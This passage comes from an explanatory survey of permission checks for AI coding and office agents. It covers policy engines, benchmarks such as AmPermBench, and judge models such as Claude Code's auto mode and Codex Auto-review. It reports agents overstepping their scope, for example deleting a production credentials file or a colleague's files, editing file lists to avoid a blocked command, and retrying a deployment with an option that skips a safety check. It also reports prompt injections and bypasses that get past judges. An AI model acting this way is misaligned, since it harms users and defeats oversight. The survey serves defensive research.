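However, they apply to abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", and they assume that Tether infers these correctly from each command's system calls. Sistla and colleagues tested this assumption by generating random file operations, carrying them out in many ways, and comparing Tether's inferences with the known answers. They also had a model try to get around an early version, and it succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because Tether overlooked hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, the success rate was zero, but this test covered only ten tasks.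 Someone also has to label the sensitive files correctly beforehand.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, deal with permissions that an agent uses up, such as the right to send one payment. These can behave in surprising ways when someone edits them. Suppose an engine searches its permissions in order and uses the first that fits:

1. one refund to Baker
2. one refund to Adler

Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, one to refund Baker and one to refund Adler. It can refund both customers in either order. A colleague then widens the first permission to "one refund to Baker or Adler". If the agent refunds Adler first, the engine uses up the first permission, and Baker's legitimate refund fails because the remaining permission is only for Adler. The agent could also do harm by refunding Adler twice. In Cedar, an extra permit can never cause a refusal, because permits aren't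 used up.

Agenra checks whether a change preserves every sequence of calls that worked before. In a test of 51 sample changes, it approved all 21 that preserved every sequence and none of the 30 that broke at least one. Its engine subtracts from the limit before a tool runs, so an agent can't get a second attempt by claiming that the first one failed.

The proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time and that tools have only the effects listed in their descriptions. They don't cover the Python code around the engine. If the company's directory returns the wrong address for a customer, Agenra will enforce delivery to that address.

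A policy change that preserves old tasks can still allow harm. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that may send one report to Alice. Raising the limit to two breaks nothing that worked before, so Agenra approves the change, and the agent can now send the report twice.

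## When a permitted call may not be what the user wanted

A policy engine can't enforce a requirement that its policy leaves out, as Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge about Agenra. Often the requirement is missing because the user never stated it, rather than through a mistake in writing the policy.

### The same words with different permission

Suppose Ana and Ben share a storage system, and each tells an agent to "delete the stale experiment files for tickets 4800 to 4899." Ana looks after the team's storage and means everyone's files, while Ben means only his own. Both have the technical right to delete any of the files. If each agent then proposes to delete a file that belongs to their colleague Cleo, only Ana has authorized the deletion.

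If a checker receives the same request, conversation, call and file details in both cases, it has no basis for treating them differently. Allowing the call is a miss for Ben, and blocking it is a false block for Ana. Let *p* be the share of cases with this input that are unauthorized, and suppose the checker blocks them with probability *q*. Its expected error rate is

*E*(*q*) = *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*,

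where the first term counts misses and the second counts false blocks. This is a straight line in *q*, so its lowest value lies at one end. Always allowing gives *p*, always blocking gives 1 − *p*, and therefore

*E* ≥ min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

If 40 of 100 such cleanup requests are unauthorized, allowing every deletion causes 40 misses, and blocking every deletion causes 60 false blocks. Tossing a coin causes 20 misses and 30 false blocks on average. No checker can get below 40 errors, because even a better model, which can estimate *p* more accurately, can't tell which 40 requests are unauthorized.

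Minimizing the number of errors may not be the best aim. If deleting a colleague's file does ten times as much harm as a false block, allowing everything causes 400 units of harm and blocking everything causes 60.

New information lowers the bound if it differs between users like Ana and users like Ben. Suppose the checker learns that 50 of the requests come from storage administrators and 50 from other staff, and that 5 of the administrators' requests and 35 of the other staff's are unauthorized. It can allow the administrators' requests and block the rest, which leaves 5 misses and 15 false blocks.

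*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the same reasoning to data leaks, where a safe agent and a leaky one can produce the same observation.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) argues that intent can't be confirmed even after the action. A company can find out later whether a payment exceeded its budget, but it can't observe what the user had in mind. It has only the user's feedback, which depends partly on how well things turned out. The paper recommends that systems report whether an action passed the rules and, separately, an estimate of whether it matches the user's intent, clearly marked as uncertain. The argument seems too strong for Ben's case, since he could say immediately that he meant his own files. But it applies to estimating *p*, because users who never notice a wrong deletion don't report it.

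### Four kinds of missing information

A checker may lack information about what the user permitted or about the action itself, and these two gaps need different remedies.

| What is missing | Example | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| What the user permitted | whether Ben's request covers colleagues' files | Ben's answer, or a rule that he or his employer has set |
| What the target is | whether job 4819 belongs to Ben | a lookup, or the results of earlier tool calls |
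| What the code will do | whether `make clean` deletes the source code | a trial run, as in CAPER, or a tool whose code is fixed |
| What the content means | whether a summary of interview feedback is accurate | a person or judge model that compares the summary with its source |

The remedies address different problems. A lookup can show that a file belongs to Cleo, and a trial run can show that the command deletes it, but neither can show whether Ben's request covered that file. A rule that permits only Ben's files is useless if the checker receives a file number and can't look up the owner.

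The content of a call is also hard to check, because the correct and incorrect versions can use the same tool, recipient and file. Most of the attacks Sapien failed to block were of this kind. A judge model can compare a summary with the interview notes, but it may misread them.

Tracing what influenced a call doesn't show whether the user authorized it either. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tested AgentWatcher, a monitor for calls that outside text may have improperly influenced. When the outside text agreed with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorized actions and 4 of 24 authorized ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48 actions, including the 24 the user had authorized.

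### AmPermBench

To measure permission errors, researchers need to know what was permitted, even when the request doesn't make it clear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete code branches. The requests vary in how explicit the instruction is, how precisely it identifies the target, and whether a mistake would affect a low-impact or high-impact environment. An answer key lists the permitted targets for each request.

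The most loosely worded requests refer to "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, without the word "my", but the key still permits only the user's own jobs. It therefore treats every user like Ben, and a checker that treated a user like Ana would be marked wrong.

Ji and colleagues tested Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model judges many of the agent's actions. The agent attempted 142 changes outside the permitted set, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81.0%. Of those 115, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allowed without consulting the second model. The agent sometimes edited the file that listed the stored objects when it couldn't find the expected command. For the actions the second model judged, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false-block rate was 31.9%.

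### Stating the scope

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated how many of these errors come from the checkers and how many from the requests. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on the 128 AmPermBench tasks and on 244 prompt-injection cases from AgentDojo, and recorded every action the agents submitted to their checkers. All the out-of-scope actions came from AmPermBench.

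| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Within each product, the checker barely separated out-of-scope actions from authorized ones. Codex blocked 7% of out-of-scope actions and 10% of authorized ones, while Qwen Code blocked 20% and 31%. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the three products. These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions.

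The wording of the requests explains much of this. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs. These rules limited the work to certain owners, environments or software components. A checker could have blocked those actions only by guessing the rule, so the high miss rates mostly reflect how readily the checkers assumed an action was allowed. The agents also overstepped far less when the request was precise. At most 3% of requests that named the target led to an out-of-scope proposal. When the request gave a range of tickets without the word "my", the share was 31% for both Claude Code and Qwen Code, and 75% for Codex.

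Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the recorded actions to the checkers without executing them, changing one condition at a time. With a stronger model from the same vendor, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on 224 authorized AgentDojo actions rose from 23 to 134.

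More context didn't reliably help either. In a shared checking procedure that ran nine models in ten settings, the overall miss rate was 58% with the default input, 62% with tool outputs added, and 59% with the targets' current owner and status also added. The extra facts reduced false blocks from 25% to 16%. They lowered the miss rate from 80% to 56% for Claude Sonnet 5 but raised it from 36% to 53% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Knowing that Cleo owns a file can make a checker more suspicious, but it doesn't reveal whether Ben's request included her files.

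The largest improvement came from adding a scope statement to each request. For one cleanup task, the statement permitted deleting only artifacts in the `dev` environment that belonged to the user `alex` and to the component `auth`. It gave conditions and didn't list the files. Here are the results on the same recorded actions:

| Checker | Miss rate, without and with statement | False-block rate, without and with statement |
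|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 92%, 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% |

The rates without a scope statement differ from those in the first table because the checkers judged the actions again. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so small differences between its results mean little. The drop with scope statements is much larger than this variation. Misses and false blocks both fell, whereas a stricter threshold would have reduced misses but increased false blocks.

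Once the rules were explicit, facts about the target became useful. In the shared procedure, scope statements alone lowered the miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs lowered it to 2%. The benefit of tool outputs was clearest for job cancellations, where the command often contains only a job number. Checkers missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations when they had only the scope statement, and 4% when they also had tool outputs.

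Some checkers still didn't follow a rule they had apparently understood. Codex rates both how well the user authorized an action and how risky it is. In one run with scope statements, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk, usually mentioning that the action was reversible or small. If a policy engine can look up the fields that define the scope, such as owner and environment, a fixed rule that blocks out-of-scope actions regardless of risk is safer than a sentence that a model weighs against other considerations.

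Yang and colleagues also had the agents repeat the 128 tasks from the beginning with scope statements. In 384 runs, no agent proposed an action labeled out of scope in the key. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code often left tasks incomplete after the system denied its attempts to write memory files. In ordinary use, much of the benefit may therefore come from the agent following the statement, before a checker has to block anything.

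These results probably overstate what users would achieve, because the researchers derived the statements from the answer key, which made each one complete and correct. The samples of out-of-scope actions were small, especially for Claude Code, and came from one benchmark designed to be ambiguous. No attacker tried to exploit the statements.

### Overeager agents without a checker

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep on harmless requests when no permission checker is active. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing junk, project files and `.env.old`, which looks like a leftover but is the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agents tested deleted the file.

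The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four products and six models. Each scenario contains traps, which are fixed tests for particular out-of-scope actions. A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one trap. Qu and colleagues included a scenario only if the agent could finish the task without triggering a trap and if a scripted reckless run triggered more traps than a scripted cautious one.

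Qu and colleagues also ran 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in a passage stating what the user consented to. In Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6, removing the passage raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8%, so the agent sometimes exceeded its scope even when the passage was included. Qu and colleagues treat the passage as a flaw in a benchmark because the agent no longer has to infer the boundary, but that is a reason for users to include it. The average benefit may be much smaller. In a wider set of scenarios that also varied the wording, files and traps, the difference for GLM-4.6 was 2.6 percentage points.

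The choice of product had a larger effect:

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, had the lowest rates with every model and completed about as many tasks as the others. Its rates exclude runs that timed out. A person reviewed 50 runs from across the benchmark and found that the automatic tests had caught every overeager run among them, but that about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms, all in one type of scenario.

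### Asking the user

Ben can supply the missing permission in a few words, after which his case no longer looks like Ana's. But each question interrupts someone. Let *m* be the cost of a miss, *f* the cost of a false block and *a* the cost of a question. If the user always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when

*a* < min(*p* · *m*, (1 − *p*) · *f*).

The right-hand side is the expected loss from the better guess. With *p* = 0.4, *m* = 10 and *f* = 1, it is 0.6, so asking is worthwhile if the loss from asking is less than 60% of the loss from a false block. If only 1% of such requests were unauthorized, the figure would be 0.1, and the system should usually allow the call without asking. Bhatia and Neuman recommend basing the threshold mainly on whether the action can be reversed, and warn that too many questions train users to approve without reading.

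Agents often fail to ask for clarification when they should. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 versions of 69 operations tasks. When the request identified one exact target and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest descriptions of the target, that share fell to 8.6%. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread through a shared or production system (64.0%) as when its effects were contained (65.5%).

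How often agents asked the user a question depended on both the model and the harness. The share of runs with a question ranged from 1.7% for DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode to 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but 10.5% in OpenCode.

Office agents have the same weakness. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks and told them to ask if a request was ambiguous. The models made a change before asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks. In a separate trial with three models, a policy of confirming changes cut unauthorized changes by 52–71%, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13–17 percentage points. People may also disagree about when a question is necessary. Human annotators agreed that 10 of 13 supposedly ambiguous tasks needed one.

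The agent has to ask for permission as well as information. In the customer-service agent described in *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a customer who gives a reason for cancelling has only supplied information. The agent still has to show the customer the exact cancellation and get approval for it. Each approval covers one execution, and any change to the action requires new approval. The storage agent could find out whose files Ben meant by showing him a list of the files with their owners, but not by asking "Which tickets?"

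### Inferring a narrow scope

The system can instead assume the narrowest reasonable reading of the request without asking the user. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes turning the user's request into a bounded record that the server enforces. It defines intent by the content of the request, since nobody can observe the user's state of mind. For the storage request, the record might permit actions only on files the requester owns.

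This gives Ben what he wanted but leaves Ana with an unfinished cleanup. Her problem is usually easier to fix, because she can see the remaining files and ask again, whereas Cleo's file may be gone for good. A narrow reading can still do harm in other tasks. The LessWrong post *the tests passed the patch still guessed* describes a software policy that should apply to every queue. An agent that changes only the queue mentioned in the ticket has done too little, even though its change looks disciplined.

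A narrow scope is more practical if the system can carry out part of a proposal. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the planning agent has no tools. For each step, the planner states a goal and quotes the user's words, and a smaller trusted model writes the tool call for whatever part the user authorized. In one test, the planner's instructions included harmless extra work that the user hadn't requested. The system completed the user's own task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 of 30 for a reviewer that could only accept or refuse whole commands.

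The contracts didn't reduce unauthorized actions on AmPermBench, though. These occurred in 10 of 96 runs, the same number as with a reviewer that was given only the user's words and the command. With a reviewer that was also given the planner's goal and quotation, they occurred in two runs, but that reviewer allowed changes in only nine. When Wang and colleagues clarified what the environment names meant, between 40% and 49% of the runs that changed something still changed a wrong target. The planner's goal records the planner's interpretation of what the user meant, and the trusted model couldn't inspect the environment to check it.

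### Requiring scope in advance

A system can also refuse to start until the scope is explicit. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this could prevent most errors, but somebody has to write the rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

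These participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Their blocking rate for excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action individually. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so part of the difference may come from who took part.

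Choosing "ask" was understandable, since the categories didn't match the limits of the task. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass nobody had mentioned, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have been right. Yang and colleagues' statements were more useful because each described the permitted targets of a particular task.

An employer can reduce how much users have to write by setting a default. For example, an agent may change only what the requesting user owns unless the request explicitly includes more. Ben then has nothing to add, but Ana has to write "everyone's files". This extends default deny from tools to scope, since permission is denied unless it is stated.

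Ownership doesn't usefully limit the refund agent, because the worker may refund any customer. The company could require a transaction number in every refund request, which would determine both the recipient and the amount. But the worker would then have to search the payment records herself, which is most of the work she wanted the agent to do.

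## Using a model as the judge

When a request doesn't specify its scope, a fixed rule can't determine whether a particular call falls within it. Many products pass such calls to a judge model, which reads the request and the proposed call and decides whether the call should run.

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a judge that Google offered in preview in November 2026. Google's example is a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. The team's one policy, written in plain English, is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses until the earnings release. The judge allows an email containing those results to the company's controller but refuses one to an outside investor. A Cedar rule can't recognize unreleased results in a message, so a rule that limited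 recipients to company addresses would block all outside email.

Google's judge also compares each call with the user's request, and a call has to pass both checks. In another of Google's cases, hidden text in a planning document tells the agent to delete the drafts in a folder. The judge blocks the deletion because the user didn't ask for it and no policy allows it.

A model judge is less predictable than fixed rules. Google warns that its judge's verdicts may vary, and recommends reviewing them in a trial mode before enforcing them. The judge also needs the relevant facts in writing, so Google advises putting the earnings date in the agent's instructions. Google's judge doesn't check streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece, so it doesn't protect applications that stream their model's output.

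### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published a detailed account of the judge in Claude Code's auto mode. According to its *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code start in this mode by default in the terminal and VS Code. Anthropic made it the default after a study in which auto mode caught a larger number of dangerous commands than human reviewers did.

In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, most calls never reach the judge. Claude Code immediately runs tools that only read or search files, and anything the user's narrow allow rules permit. It also edits files in the project folder without consulting the judge, because the user can review those changes through version control. The judge handles the rest, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and file changes elsewhere on the computer. The user's deny rules apply before the judge, so it can't overrule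 them.

The judge, which at the time was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, works in two stages:

1. It gives a one-word answer, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If the answer is "allow", the call runs.
2. If the answer is "block", the judge gets the same input again but reasons step by step before it decides. This second verdict is final.

The second stage takes more computation because the model writes out its reasoning, but few calls need it. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, so the system can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

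The judge's prompt has a fixed part, which explains how to assess an action, and three parts that users can edit. The first lists the places the user trusts. Anthropic says that by default these are only the working folder and the project's configured remote repositories. The second contains more than 20 rules that block actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, turning off logging or searching for credentials. The third lists exceptions, such as installing software packages that the project already declares.

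The judge checks the block rules, then the exceptions, and then whether the user authorized the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorize the agent to act. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a command to deploy software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. Auto mode should block the second attempt because the user asked for a deployment but didn't authorize skipping the check.

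Anthropic tells the judge to assess what a command will do rather than how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge can read the script in the earlier tool call. It can't read a script that came with the project, because the contents would appear only in tool outputs, which the judge doesn't receive.

### Why the judge reads so little

Claude Code removes the agent's own messages and all tool outputs from the conversation before passing it to the judge, leaving only the user's messages and the tool calls.

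The agent's messages could lead the judge to allow a bad call. For example, an agent about to delete something may write that it created the target itself, and the judge may accept that claim. Tool outputs are dangerous because they can contain planted instructions. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's credentials to a web address "for validation", and the agent follows it. If the judge isn't shown tool outputs, the file's text can't mislead it directly. It still sees that the call would send credentials to an address the user never mentioned, which is enough reason to block it.

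Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the judge worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the longer text was harder to read and included the agent's own account of events. The judge missed the fewest overeager actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

The judge often can't tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never named that job, the agent may have found the ID in a list or made it up. Showing the judge tool outputs can help, and in Yang and colleagues' tests this reduced misses further once the request stated its scope.

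By August 2026, Anthropic had begun to give the judge selected facts, which help it without exposing it to everything the agent has read. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the judge is now shown which files have changed. Before the agent uploads code, Claude Code checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

The agent still reads tool outputs in full, so a separate program scans them for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. An attack succeeds only if it misleads the agent despite this scan and the judge, which never reads the planted text, approves the resulting call.

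### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. It measured misses on 52 overeager actions from real sessions and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | False blocks, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

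The reasoning stage reduces false blocks but increases misses, because it can only reverse blocks, and some of those were correct. To see what this means in practice, suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 20 are unauthorized. The number 20 is an assumption, since Anthropic gives no such figure. With the rates for real calls and overeager actions, the expected results are:

| | Unauthorized calls caught | Unauthorized calls missed | False alarms |
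|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 19 | 1 | 848 |
| Both stages | 17 | 3 | 40 |

Over 10,000 calls, the reasoning stage removes about 800 false alarms but lets through about two more unauthorized calls. About 70% of the remaining blocks are still mistaken, and that share would rise to 96% if only two of the calls were unauthorized.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, which in the example would mean two to six missed calls. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so the rate could differ for overeager actions that nobody noticed.

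In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had consented to. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent tried to force-push, which can overwrite a project's history. The judge treated the request as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as covering a similar action later. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the judge's prompt, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

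### Why independent tests found more errors

Anthropic's figures look much better than the 70.3% miss rate and 31.9% false-block rate that Ji and colleagues measured for the judge on AmPermBench, but AmPermBench's requests are deliberately vague. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, where the limits of a request are usually clearer.

The false-block rates differ for a similar reason. In AmPermBench, every action changes something, such as a running job or a stored file, and permitted actions closely resemble unauthorized ones, while employees' everyday calls include many routine commands that a judge has little reason to block. Ji and colleagues regard their results as a stress test that doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures. Neither set of results gives a reliable error rate for another company's work.

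The exemption for project files also mattered in AmPermBench, where edits to these files made up 36.8% of the 253 changes the agents attempted. Auto mode missed 92.9% of unauthorized actions in tasks that involved cleaning up stored files, where an agent could edit the list of files instead of running a delete command.

Wu and colleagues found a different limitation when they compared auto mode with CAPER, which shows the judge a command's observed effects. They ran both systems inside Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. On tasks where an ordinary-looking tool secretly damaged a file, 62.7% of runs ended in harm with auto mode's usual check and 6.9% with CAPER. On the more varied SABER tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 10.0%.

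In one of these tasks, the user asks the agent to deploy a project by running `./tool`, a compiled program that also overwrites a source file. Auto mode allowed the command. The user had explicitly named it, so the judge had no reason to block it for lack of consent, and even a more careful reading of the conversation wouldn't have revealed the damage.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's judge for Codex handles a narrower set of calls, those that need to go beyond the limits of Codex's sandbox. Codex requests approval for these calls, and a second Codex agent can decide in place of the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

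This judge reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool outputs as well as the user's messages and the tool calls. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. It could therefore check who owns a job before approving its deletion, which Claude Code's judge can't do. But its wider access also exposes it to planted text and the agent's own arguments.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The judge reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. In separate tests, it approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. It refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections that tried to steal data or run an attacker's code.

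These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because OpenAI built its own test cases. The number of reviews is low largely because the sandbox settles nearly 93% of the actions without a judge. The judge therefore never reviews harm done inside the sandbox, such as the deletion of a project's source code. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could act there without review, or write a request that looks harmless. They write that the design "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". Their testers also found ways to mislead the judge into approving commands.

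### The outside tests of August 2026

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, each repeated ten times. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

The results without a judge help explain the difference. On average, only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded without a judge, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded without a judge, and Auto-review cut that rate by more than two-thirds. The test is therefore better evidence for the value of OpenAI's judge than of Anthropic's. It used browser tools built by Trajectory Labs, not the companies' own, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the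 results.

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety problems, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones got past the judge. Anthropic then gave the judge more context, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This suggests that the improvement was not limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied.

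A fixed set of attacks doesn't test a judge against someone who keeps adjusting an attack until it works. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode with Claude Opus 5 later that August. His attacks succeeded in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. These samples are too small to estimate a success rate, but they show that auto mode isn't immune, despite the zero in the commissioned test.

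### Leaving the judge only the unclear calls

A system can reduce its dependence on a judge by settling most calls in other ways. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, use provenance, the record of where each argument came from. Their system checks a call in up to three steps:

1. A small statistical model, trained on recorded runs, examines the sources of the arguments and the order of the calls. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as unclear.
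2. For an unclear call, a program checks sensitive values such as account numbers. It allows the call only if these values are known from earlier legitimate runs and also come from a trusted source.
3. A judge model decides the rest.

Suppose a user writes "pay the bill from bills.txt", and the file contains a new account number. The user asked for this payment, but the new number comes from an untrusted file, so neither of the first two steps can settle whether to allow it. The judge gets the request, the call, the source of each argument and a short excerpt from the file. It should allow a number that appears in the normal text of the bill, although this means a convincing fake bill would probably get through. It should block a number from a passage containing instructions, such as "use this account instead".

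On Sequeira and Iqbal's benchmark, only 3.1% of decisions reached the judge. The system blocked 3.6% of legitimate runs and missed 3.2% of attacks. The judge alone blocked 2.0% of legitimate runs and missed 4.6% of attacks, so the other steps added little accuracy. But they cut the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07 and made the system less dependent on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a prompt not tuned for the task, the judge alone blocked 18.0% of legitimate runs and missed 24.5% of attacks.

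The statistical model learns what is normal for an agent, so it can treat unfamiliar tasks as suspicious. When Sequeira and Iqbal trained the system on their own benchmark and tested it on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, it blocked 35.6% of legitimate runs. It also relies on the agent to report where each value came from, although it checks some of these reports against the text.

### A classifier trained on the wrong text

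*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) also puts other checks before the judge, and one of them misfired badly. It applies fixed rules first, then a set of known attack patterns and a text classifier, a small model that sorts text into "injection" and "safe". Fokou trained the classifier on about 16,000 labeled prompts, and it sorted 98.8% of similar prompts correctly.

Tool calls are a different kind of text, and when the classifier examined every type of action, it blocked 14 of 50 legitimate actions with complete confidence, including ordinary file edits and emails. Parallax's judge blocked four more, bringing the total false-block rate to 36%. Fokou attributes those four to variation in the judge's verdicts between runs.

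Fokou then exempted seven types of action from the classifier and sent them to the judge instead. With this change, Parallax blocked none of the 50 legitimate actions and stopped 277 of 280 attacks, down from all 280. These results are probably optimistic, because Fokou had added rules and patterns after earlier tests revealed gaps.

The judge in Parallax receives only the proposed action, without the user's request or the conversation. This leaves little text that could mislead the judge, but it means the judge can't determine whether the user wanted the action. All three attacks it missed were ambiguous without that context. In one, the agent sent data to an address that looked like a validation service, which would have been fine if the user had asked for it.

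### Judges that can only narrow

The harm a mistaken judge can do depends on how the system combines the judge's verdicts with the rules. If a call must pass both the rules and the judge, the judge can only narrow what the rules permit. If passing either is enough, the judge can allow calls that the rules don't permit.

Suppose the refund agent's rules permit payments of up to $500 to known customers, and an attacker plants a memo that fools the judge into approving everything. If the judge can only restrict what the rules permit, the attacker can still get at most $500 per payment, sent to a known customer's account. If the judge can also approve payments the rules don't permit, the agent could send $5,000 to any account.

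The choice also affects both error rates. Suppose the rules alone miss 30% of bad calls and block 10% of good ones, while the judge alone misses 17% and blocks 0.4%. However their mistakes overlap, the combined rates have these limits:

| | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both must allow the call | at most 17% | at least 10% |
| Either can allow the call | at least 30% | at most 0.4% |

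A judge that can only refuse calls the rules allow never lets through more harmful calls than the rules alone would, but it can't approve a legitimate call that the rules refuse. Such a judge suits the refund agent, whose few tools are easy to describe in rules. It suits a coding agent less well, because nobody can list in advance all the commands the agent will need. Judges for coding agents can therefore usually grant permission.

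| Design | Calls the judge decides | If it wrongly allows a call |
|---|---|---|
| Google | every tool call, except in streamed responses | the agent's other permissions still apply |
| Auto mode | calls that no rule or exemption settles | the call runs |
| Auto-review | requests to go beyond the sandbox | the action runs outside those limits |
| Agent-Sentry | calls that provenance and known values leave open | the call runs |
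| Parallax | calls that the rules assign to it or the classifier is unsure about | the call runs |

OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is accurate in that it doesn't change which actions need approval. But an action the judge approves goes beyond limits the sandbox would otherwise have enforced, so a fooled judge can allow harm that the sandbox alone would have prevented.

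A system that lets its judge grant permission can still rule out some actions entirely. In August 2026, Anthropic described a category of actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, that auto mode should never approve, even at the user's request. Misread consent then no longer matters for those actions, but the judge still has to recognize that a call belongs in the category. An ordinary deny rule or a network proxy can block a call without relying on the judge.

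## Asking a person, and what follows a refusal

When neither a rule nor a judge model settles a call, the policy engine can return its third verdict, "ask". The harness then holds the call and shows a person a prompt. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent was working.

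Asking only works if someone is there to answer. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode in Claude Code automatically approves a call that matches an explicit "ask" rule, not even the mode that skips nearly all other checks. For scripts that run unattended, the `dontAsk` mode never prompts and runs only what someone approved in advance.

### What an approval should fix

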